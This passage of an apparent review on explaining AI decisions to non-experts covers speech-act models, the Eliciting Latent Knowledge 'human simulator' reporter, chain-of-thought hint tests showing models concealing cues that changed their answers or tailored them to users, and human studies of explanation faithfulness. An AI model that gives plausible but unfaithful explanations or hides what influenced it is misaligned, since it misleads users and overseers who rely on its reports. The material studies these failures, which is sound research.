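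The rational speech acts model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this reasoning into arithmetic. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) presents it in three layers, starting with a literal listener who knows only what the words mean. A speaker then chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener interprets the words by thinking about the speaker. In symbols:

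Literal listener: L₀(w | m) ∝ P(w) · [m is true in w]

Speaker: S(m | w) ∝ exp(α · (ln L₀(w | m) − cost(m)))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | m) ∝ P(w) · S(m | w)

Here w is a possible state of the world, m is a message, and P(w) is how likely the listener thought w was before hearing the message. The sign ∝ means the values still need to be scaled so that they add up to 1. The cost covers the effort of a message, such as its length. The number α, called the speaker's rationality, measures how reliably the speaker picks the message that works best.

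Suppose a loan applicant has high debt and some late payments, and thinks the lender is equally likely to be using any of three rules. Under the first, the decision depends only on debt, so clearing it would be enough for approval. Under the second, it depends only on late payments. Under the third, it depends on both, and the applicant would have to fix both. The lender can say "debt mattered", "late payments mattered" or "both mattered". The model applies no penalty to any message, and α is 1.

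"Debt mattered" is true whether debt alone decides or both factors do, so the literal listener gives each of these rules a probability of 1/2. "Both mattered" is true only if both factors decide, so the literal listener becomes certain of that rule.

With α at 1 and no costs, the speaker's formula simplifies to S(m | w) ∝ L₀(w | m). If debt alone decides, the only true message is "debt mattered", and the speaker always sends it. If both decide, the three messages have weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 2, gives the bottom row of this table.

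| Rule | "Debt mattered" | "Late payments mattered" | "Both mattered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt decides | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Late payments decide | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both decide | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

To interpret "debt mattered", the pragmatic listener compares the entries in the first column. The rules were equally likely to begin with, so the probability that debt alone decides is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4), or 4/5. The literal meaning alone would give 1/2. The probability is higher because a lender who knew that late payments also mattered would often have mentioned them. Raising α to 2 increases it to 6/7.

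All of this depends on the listener being right about how the speaker chooses what to say. Suppose the lender's software has room for one reason and prints "debt" whenever debt played a part. The top and bottom entries in the first column are then both 1, so the applicant's probability should stay at 1/2. An applicant who doesn't know the rule will raise it to 4/5, even though the lender has said nothing false.

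In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) offer a way to measure the harm. They adapt the speech acts model to causal explanation and change the speaker's aim to improving the listener's decisions, such as whether to replace a thatched roof after a neighbour's thatched house burns down. They define an explanation's goodness as the listener's reward after hearing it minus the reward they would have got without it.

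Suppose approval is worth 10 to the applicant, clearing the debt subtracts 2, and waiting for the late payments to age subtracts 3. With no explanation, the best plan is to do both, which is sure to work and leaves 10 − 5 = 5. If a true explanation makes the applicant 4/5 sure that only the debt matters, they will just clear the debt, because they expect 8 − 2 = 6 from doing so. But if the late payments matter too, the lender refuses again and the applicant ends up with −2 instead of 5, so the explanation's goodness is −2 − 5 = −7.

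Harding and colleagues assume in their examples that the speaker knows the true causes and wants only to help the listener, though they say that future work could drop both assumptions. Neither assumption is safe for machine explanations, because a lender has interests of its own, and a language model explaining its own output may leave out a cause it has no access to. The listener then can't infer anything from the omission, however fluent the rest of the explanation is.

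People sometimes allow for a speaker's motives. Miller describes an experiment in which participants read an account of a car accident that assumed some false details. They later remembered these details as facts if the account came from a neutral bystander, but not if it came from the driver. Miller expects that people who already distrust a system will also see its explanations as biased. But a loan applicant could easily assume that a lender's software is neutral.

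The experiments with David suggest a simple remedy: telling people how the system picks its reasons. Irrelevant facts stopped affecting people's predictions once they knew that the facts were random. A line such as "we list one reason even if there were several" might likewise stop omissions from affecting predictions, though this is a guess based on a study about grades.

Developers can also train an explainer to anticipate its listener. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) reports an experiment that did this with image classifiers. Listeners were more accurate with an explainer trained to be useful to them than with one trained only for fidelity. Their accuracy on different kinds of image also tracked the classifier's more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.73 instead of 0.41 on one large dataset. But the listeners were models, so these gains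 might not carry over to people any better than the code-like messages in the guessing game did.

### What the recipient has to know already

In another example from Harding and colleagues, a woman explains her tan by saying that she has just been in Rome. Her friend can work out that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside. But if he knows that it rained in Rome all week, the same words don't explain her tan. How well an explanation works therefore depends on what the listener already knows and can infer from it.

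Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, prove a version of this for people who use a model's predictions to make decisions. They distinguish three things that a person might understand:

- The task decision boundary is the true rule connecting inputs to correct answers. For a lender, it separates applicants who would repay from those who wouldn't.
- The model decision boundary is the rule that the model applies, which separates the applicants it approves from those it refuses.
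- Model error is the set of cases where these two rules give different answers.

They examined 32 earlier studies of explanations and found that every quantitative measure of understanding fit this scheme. Forward simulation tests understanding of the model's decision boundary. Asking people to make the best decision they can with a model's help tests understanding of the task, and often of model error as well.

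Their first theorem shows that an explanation derived from the model can help a person predict the model's output when they can't see it. The second shows that if people can already see the output, an explanation derived from the model alone can't help them judge what the right answer is, or whether the model has made a mistake, unless they bring some intuition about the task.

Software computes the explanation from the model, so the explanation contains no information about the truth that the model lacks. Chen and colleagues assume that the model already uses all the information it has to make its prediction, so someone who knows nothing about the task can't do better than accept that prediction. On tasks where people don't already know the answers, a person and a model together therefore can't outperform both the person alone and the model alone unless the person has intuitions about the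 task.

They give the example of an alien who can't read any human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the software highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model puts articles containing that string in the sports category, but not whether they belong there.

People with no training in machine learning may still know things that help them spot a problem with a model. Doctors could see what was wrong with the asthma rule in the pneumonia model because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A refused applicant may know something just as useful, such as that the late payment on file was the bank's mistake.

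An explanation might also teach people something new about the task. In a collection of real and fake hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as important for spotting fakes, which would baffle most people. All the hotels were in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to name a particular street or neighbourhood. Someone who worked this out from the highlighted word would get better at spotting fakes, which is the kind of benefit the AI researcher Donald Michie wanted from machine learning.

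To show how people use intuition, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to guess from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. Participants saw a prediction and a highlighted feature, both of which the researchers had made up. Those who saw the features labeled "feature A" and "feature B" agreed with the prediction 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names.

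Seventy of the people who saw the real names believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with the prediction 91% of the time when the software highlighted education and 84% when it highlighted age, although the predictions were the same. The explanation changed how willing people were to accept a prediction, even though it contained no evidence that the prediction was correct.

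Chen and colleagues say that this experiment doesn't directly test their theorems. The theorems cover only understanding of one case at a time, by a person whose picture of the model stays fixed, and they don't cover explanations that use information about the truth. A lender could therefore get around the second theorem by adding that the network is right 90% of the time when late payments weigh most heavily, and Chen and colleagues recommend something like this.

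### Telling people what they would believe anyway

If people more readily accept explanations that match their intuitions, training a system on their reactions might teach it to give such explanations. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a precise version of this worry in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of an imaginary AI that guards a diamond.

The AI considers complicated sequences of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each one. People watch the predicted videos and approve the ones in which the diamond looks safe. But the diamond would also look safe if a thief had swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have represented the tampering, and Christiano and colleagues want to be able to ask the AI about it.

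The obvious method is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the same internal computation to answer questions like "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it would also answer truthfully in harder ones.

Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator puts what the AI has represented about the vault into human terms. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the actions. Their answers differ only when something has fooled the people, so training on cases that people judge correctly does not favor the translator. If a person labels even one training case wrongly, the simulator scores higher, because it reproduces the mistake.

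The same could happen with a language model that explains a network's credit decisions. Suppose its developers reward it whenever people approve of an explanation, and most people expect late payments to count against an applicant. Late payments usually do, so a truthful explanation usually wins approval. But suppose the network refuses someone because of an odd interaction between the number of loans and the date of the last application. A simulator would attribute the refusal to late payments, and the applicant would find this false explanation clear, relevant and convincing.

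This is awkward for the theories of explanation as communication, nearly all of which recommend modelling what the recipient believes. Miller wants systems to do it, the speech acts model is built on it, and the definition of agentic interpretability includes it. A human simulator would be very good at it. Modelling the recipient doesn't necessarily make a system dishonest, since a good teacher also needs to know what the student believes. But an explanation that seems successful to the recipient could have come from either of the two reporters.

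Christiano and colleagues didn't claim that real systems work like this. They rejected a training method if they could describe one plausible case in which it fails, even if that case is unlikely. They also thought training might plausibly produce the translator, because the AI already understands the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer, but they noted that nobody had an argument to guarantee it. Experimenters have since studied how training on approval affects language models in practice.

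Researchers have found theoretical problems with simple fixes. The simulator's answers depend only on what people can see, so one idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state. In its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, explains that a reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary as much as required without being any more truthful.

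More approval from people who are equally easy to fool wouldn't help either. To tell the reporters apart, experimenters need cases where they know the truth but the people judging the answers would get it wrong. They can construct some, for example by planting a strange rule in a credit model and checking whether the explanations mention it. This is much harder for the questions that worry Christiano and colleagues most, where no person knows the answer.

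## Tests of explanations that need no human subjects

Experimenters can often check a model's explanation of itself without recruiting participants, by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes. It makes sense to run these tests early, because if a model's explanations of itself are false, they can't help non-experts, however clearly they are written.

### Planting a cause

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not be a full explanation of the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to test questions, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

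Hint tests usually work roughly like this:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, assume that the hint caused the switch.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In 2025 a team at Anthropic ran the test with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought revealed its use in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, its chain of thought revealed this less than 2% of the time.

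Young tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Five of the six kinds were added text, and these changed the answer 10,276 times across 498 questions. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of the cases where its answer changed, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, and the other models fell in between. Model size had little to do with the rate.

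| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, by a strict judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag labelled as the answer key contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

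Both columns of percentages are for the same chains of thought. The strict method used a language model to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. The other method counted any telltale phrase, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds would pass the keyword search but could fail the strict judge. The strict standard seems closer to what a recipient needs, which is to know that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

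The choice of method also changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by the keyword method and seventh by the strict judge. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), puts the overall rate at 69.7%, 74.4% or 82.6% depending on the classifier. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's, probably in part because his hints were blunter. Some of the changed answers may also have been due to chance, because Young ran each version of a question only once per model. And if any extra text would have changed a model's answer, the model had no reliance on the hint to report.

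Someone using a chat system may read only the final answer, and so not learn that the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning and about 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the admission, but the answers might also leave out the hint because they summarize the reasoning and omit most of it.

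Hints can also reach a model from sources the person isn't looking at. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions that invite an opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with evidence of the user's views, either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. The evidence arrived in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, which is how an AI agent fetches outside information.

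Gema and colleagues then took the answers that matched the user's views and counted how often the models said in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor the answer. All 15 models said so less often when the evidence of those views came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It was also less common when the models had to infer the views. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The models were therefore least likely to mention influences that the user hadn't typed and might not know about.

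Passing a hint test is weaker evidence that a model's explanations are faithful than failing one is that they aren't, because a model might learn to mention suspicious hints and still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that improved results by 35 points on planted hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) examines it on standard benchmarks, where one warning sign is that a model changes its line of argument to defend the same answer to two contradictory questions.

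Parcalabescu and Frank object more generally that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside, and *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) repeats this objection. The objection is right, but an explanation that was merely consistent with the lender's other decisions could still be very useful to a refused loan applicant.

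### Predicting the model from its explanation

In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual simulation to language models' self-explanations. An observer reads a model's answer and explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related question. An explanation can fail this test by leading the observer to wrong predictions, or by applying to so few other questions that it leads to no predictions.

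The choice of related question matters. In one example, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. Asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill is a poor test of this explanation, because the observer would also have to know what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided this by taking their related questions from real records. A model might read a patient's details and say whether the patient has heart disease. The related question describes another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two details. Other language models, the predictors, guess what the first model will say about the second patient, once with its explanation of the first case and once without. Mayne and colleagues turn the difference into a score:

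NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation, and A₁ is their accuracy with it. The name is short for normalized simulatability gain, the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is one third. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the predictors.

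Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped predictors anticipate its behaviour. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 points and removed 11% to 37% of their errors. This is the best evidence so far that self-explanations contain real information about a model's behaviour, although about two thirds of the errors remained even with the best explanations.

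Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the related question wrong after reading it. This happened about 15% of the time with the smallest models and around 7% of the time with the leading ones. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and said that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so its choice killed the men both times. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

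Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models generally hide biases, although that example suggests one did. When models judged who earned more than $50,000, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading if the two people differed in education. A difference in sex, race or age had no such effect. The models seem to have had the most trouble explaining how they used the details that mattered most to the task.

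### Whether a model knows more about itself than an observer does

A self-explanation might help because the model has privileged access, meaning information about its internal state that it can use and an outside observer can't, or just because it is good at explaining models like itself. Mayne and colleagues compared self-explanations with explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. Predictors did better with the self-explanations, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues attribute this partly to privileged access.

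Binder and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2024. One model trains on records of its own behaviour, and a second model trains on the same records. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model can. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the results with planted hints conflict. Binder and colleagues found no advantage there, while Li and colleagues found one after training models to predict whether their answer would change if the hint were removed.

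Karvonen and colleagues wanted to run the comparison on behaviour that nobody had planted. They built a system in which one language model looks through another's responses for something odd, then edits the prompt in various ways to find out what causes it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing this function:

    function randomNum(max, min) {
      return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
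    }

With the values 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the usual meanings of "max" and "min" instead of following the arithmetic.

Each investigation produces claims that a model can learn from, such as "renaming the parameters would change this answer". Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. They trained two models to judge such claims about their own transcripts. Both improved substantially on new investigations and on planted hints, which they had not seen in training. After training, they performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an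 outside model that only read the transcript.

But when Karvonen and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same records, the outside model did just as well as the model that was predicting itself. This doesn't necessarily contradict Mayne and colleagues, whose outside models hadn't learned from the target's behaviour. A model may well have information about itself that an outside model lacks but could learn by observing it. The comparison also involved only two small models, with about eight billion weights each, so larger models could still have an advantage in predicting themselves.

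A non-expert probably doesn't care whether a true explanation came from introspection. The result suggests that a lender wouldn't have to rely on a model's account of itself, since a second model that had studied the first model's decisions might explain them equally well.

Judging a specific claim is also easier than thinking of the right one. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models to explain their behaviour in free text. The larger model's accuracy at saying when a hint had decided its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve.

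Jack Lindsey of Anthropic has tested self-knowledge more directly. He inserted a chosen pattern into a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, and asked the model what it noticed. Models could sometimes report what the pattern represented.

### Translating activations into words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't rely on the model's willingness to answer. They try to translate its activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build them from copies of the model they want to study, which they call the target:

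1. The target reads some text, and software records its activation at one point in that text.
2. A second copy, the activation verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages.
3. A third copy, the activation reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to make the two activations more alike.

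If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. The reported score compares this with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

FVE, or fraction of variance explained, is 0 when a reconstruction is no better than guessing the average and 1 when it is perfect. The verbalizer first learns to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

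The descriptions do seem to capture something that affects what the target does. The target, Claude Opus 4.6, had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line already included the word "rabbit", which would end the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the target's own activations. The poem changed to match about half the time.

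NLAs have also helped specialists. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In a separate test, an automated investigator had to discover a model's hidden motive without seeing the training data. Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% without one.

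NLA descriptions also contain false statements. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text occur at a substantial rate, and that more training doesn't reduce it. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs at several points in the text is more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the prompt by looking at it, but they can't check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way.

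Karvonen and colleagues tested whether NLAs help with behaviour like Gemma's coding mistake. Three of the four researchers had worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want a bad result. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim about what would change the behaviour, and let it consult an NLA up to five times. Claude did no better with the NLA than with the transcript alone, and two other tools for reading activations didn't help either.

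The NLA output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated the causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where the claim was true. A reader might learn that the model had detected the names "max" and "min" and had represented a range, but not that the names led to the wrong range. A refused applicant's question is about that kind of link.

An NLA isn't trained to write for such a reader. The reconstructor is a copy of the target, and any text that lets it recover the activation counts as a success. In early runs without the imitation stage, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score went up. The jointly trained programs in Treviso and Martins's guessing game had a similar incentive, and they came to use words in ways people couldn't follow.

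Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start from readable summaries and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from them. This mostly works. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely lowers the score, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the writing still gets steadily worse during training. Rewriting a description to be coherent, or cutting it to two or three sentences, lowers the score substantially, even though a non-expert would probably want both changes.

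The objective also doesn't depend on what the recipient wants to know. An activation encodes whatever helps the model continue the text, including its tone, its grammar and the word likely to come next. A faithful description of the moment before a model refused a loan might be mostly about the letter's formal style. It would also cover only that moment. At around 500 tokens (word fragments) per activation, describing every step of a 200-token answer would take about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Developers could add a reward for text that people find clear and satisfying, but that would bring back the incentive to tell them what they already believe.

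### Language models in place of recipients

Nearly all the observers in these tests have been language models, which cost little to run, so researchers can run thousands of trials and repeat them with every new version of an explainer. If an observer predicts better with an explanation than without it, the explanation must contain usable information. But a person without training might not be able to extract that information, or might not read far enough to find it. A language model also has no stake in the decision, whereas a refused applicant may be upset or care about only one of the reasons.

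Choosing a predictor that resembles a non-expert is difficult. Karvonen and colleagues found that free-text explanations from their trained models helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A researcher could therefore call the same explanations helpful or harmful depending on which predictor stood in for the reader. A weaker model also isn't necessarily more like an ordinary person, since it may lack common knowledge but know obscure technical terms.

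Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave language models and people similar tests. They used yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car. The observer saw the model's answer and predicted how the model would answer an altered version, such as one about a sports car. Hong and Roth altered the questions in seven ways, and observers made predictions with and without the model's explanation.

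| Observer | Gain in accuracy from the explanation |
|---|---|
| Weaker language model | about 30 points |
| Stronger language model | about 15 points |
| 28 volunteers | 2 points (61.4% to 63.4%) |

The comparison isn't quite fair to the volunteers. They saw only a sample of GPT-4's explanations, while the language models also judged explanations from two other systems. The language models seem to have been able to decline to guess, too. On one set of questions, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than chance. If a refusal to guess counted as an error, an explanation could raise the score just by getting the model to answer.

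Even so, the language models were poor substitutes for people. On the items that both answered, a language model's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The types of question on which explanations helped also differed. Changing a word such as "all" to "some" was among the alterations where explanations most reliably helped the stronger language model, but people gained only two points on those questions and did best when the altered version supplied extra facts.

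Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and language models, but with only 28 volunteers, a gain of two points could easily be chance. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from an average self-rating of 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. A test that used only language models as observers would have shown a large gain in accuracy but not the volunteers' unjustified confidence.

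The volunteers also wrote down their reasons, which show how an explanation can make a prediction worse. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. They say such details could lead people to abandon a correct prediction for a wrong one.

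## Experiments on whether people understand an explanation

Hong and Roth's experiment, with only 28 volunteers, could show that explanations made people more confident, but not whether explanations made them better at predicting a model. Larger experiments have tested this. One also tested an assumption developers often make when they score explanations by computer, that people learn more from more faithful explanations.

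### Making explanations wrong by a known amount

It is hard to measure exactly how faithful an explanation of a neural network is, because nobody has an independent record of what the network relied on. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by replacing the network with a decision rule they made up. They presented the rule's results to 200 people as an AI's decisions and drew the explanations themselves, so they knew how accurate each one was.

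Participants saw jagged lines, similar to share price charts. Each line was a random walk of 200 points, in which every point is a small random step from the one before. The researchers had added either a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, somewhere along each line. The AI labelled lines with an added peak Class A and lines with an added valley Class B. The random walk also produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily pick out the added one by eye. They needed the heatmap, a band of colour that marked the stretch behind the AI's decision. Even a perfect heatmap didn't reveal the label, because people still had to work out what to look for in the marked stretch.

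Baer and colleagues varied only the position of the heatmap. One group saw it directly over the added feature. For the other three groups, they shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it still overlapped the feature. At 70%, the heatmap covered about 21 of the 30 points that mattered.

Participants first predicted the AI's label for 20 lines and saw its label after each prediction. Then they predicted 20 more without feedback. This second round was a forward simulation test, on which someone guessing would score about 50%. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and about a third reported a technical background, which may not have included any machine learning.

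| Overlap between heatmap and feature | Average accuracy | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Average accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. A slightly inaccurate explanation might therefore not reduce people's accuracy at all, or it might reduce it by most of the 19 points by which the best group beat guessing.

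Going from 70% to 55% made no detectable difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more, which would be two extra mistakes in 20. They think this suggests a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. But people in the 70% group were already within five points of chance, so their scores had little room to fall, and a steady decline that stops at chance would produce much the same results.

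Scores also varied widely within the group with perfect explanations. Of its 51 people, 23 got at least 80% right, while many of the others stayed near chance. If those 23 averaged 90%, the remaining 28 must have averaged about 52%. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups scored above 75%. So worse explanations reduced the number of people who understood, rather than making everyone a little less accurate.

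Baer and colleagues can't explain why so many people learned so little from a perfect explanation. One clue is that when participants were asked at the end of the study what pattern the AI had used, more than one in ten described only the heatmap, saying, for example, that the AI "focused on the hot areas". These people may never have realised that the colours marked something in the line underneath. A better introduction to the format might help them, but a more accurate heatmap wouldn't.

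### Predicting the AI, naming its rule and feeling sure of it

As a second measure of understanding, Baer and colleagues checked whether each person named the peaks and valleys when asked about the pattern. In the 100% group, 12 of the 14 people who named them also predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, so people who could state the rule could usually apply it. However, of the 23 people who reached 80%, only 12 named the peaks and valleys. Nine named something else and two reported no pattern.

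Those 11 people might have known the rule without being able to put it into words, or they might have learned to use the heatmap without forming an accurate idea of what the AI was doing. One open-ended question isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. The reverse also occurred at 85%, where nine of the 17 people who named the rule scored below 80%. Some may have got credit for a lucky phrase, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct.

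Which measure matters more depends on what the recipient has to do. Being able to predict the decisions of a lender's network may be enough for a loan applicant choosing which bill to pay first, but not for an applicant contesting a refusal, who has to tell someone what the network did.

Participants' own ratings were a poorer guide than either. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37% of the 55% group, although that group was close to guessing and only two of its members could name the rule. Each of the five ratings had an average correlation with accuracy of at most 0.24 across the four groups, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations were 0.28 to 0.43 with fully correct explanations and mostly near zero with the others.

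Even in the 100% group, the ratings were somewhat related to accuracy only among the people who predicted well. Among the 28 who scored below 80%, there was almost no relation, so people who hadn't learned the rule apparently couldn't tell that they hadn't. This analysis was exploratory and the groups were small, but it suggests that surveys may miss the people it is most important to identify, those who haven't understood the explanation.

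### What a faithfulness score can stand in for

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps that overlapped 70% of the true feature did not detectably help recipients more than heatmaps that overlapped 55%, even though their computed faithfulness score was higher. Increasing the overlap from 70% to 100% helped a lot, but only for some recipients. Faithfulness scores therefore seem better for ruling explanations out than for showing that people will understand them, since recipients may learn nothing even from an explanation with a high score.

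The percentages won't transfer to other explanations. Baer and colleagues could measure overlap because they had planted the feature. Researchers more often score a real method by removing the inputs it ranks as important and checking whether the model's output changes, and nobody knows how scores on that test correspond to overlap in this experiment. Every group saw a heatmap, so the results can't show whether the inaccurate ones drew people's attention away from the answer or just didn't help.

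The imaginary AI was also always right, so the experiment included nothing like the asthma rule in the pneumonia model. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately, to see whether people notice when an accurate explanation reveals poor reasoning.

Earlier studies compared real explanation methods on photographs. In one, described by Baer and colleagues, Colin and colleagues found no clear link between the explanations' faithfulness scores and how well people could predict the model. On some sets of images, people did worse with the explanations that scored higher. But the methods also differed in how complicated their pictures were, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

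Computed scores disagreed with human judgement well before neural networks became dominant. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Jonathan Chang and colleagues, 2009) tested topic models, which sort a collection of documents into themes, each a list of words that tend to occur together. Researchers usually ranked these models by how well they predicted the words in new documents. Chang and colleagues instead showed people several words from one theme along with an intruder, and asked them to find the intruder. This is easy when the theme makes sense, as with "mortgage" in a list with "goal", "referee" and "striker", but people have to guess when the words have no clear connection.

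People often found the intruder less reliably in themes from models with better predictive scores. The score was a valid measure of prediction, but researchers had also assumed that a model which predicted well had found themes that meant something to people.

### Which explanations help people predict a model

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared how well people could predict a model's outputs with and without five kinds of explanation. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had each taken a computer science or statistics course, so they weren't clearly non-experts and may have done better than most people would.

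One network predicted whether a film review was positive, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 examples of a network's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw the network's prediction for a case and predicted its output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

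Hase and Bansal guarded against two ways that students could predict the network's answers without understanding it. In the forward test, students saw explanations only for cases they were not tested on, so no explanation could give away the answer. Hase and Bansal also chose cases so that the network was wrong as often as it was right. A student who ignored the network and guessed the true answer would therefore score about 50%.

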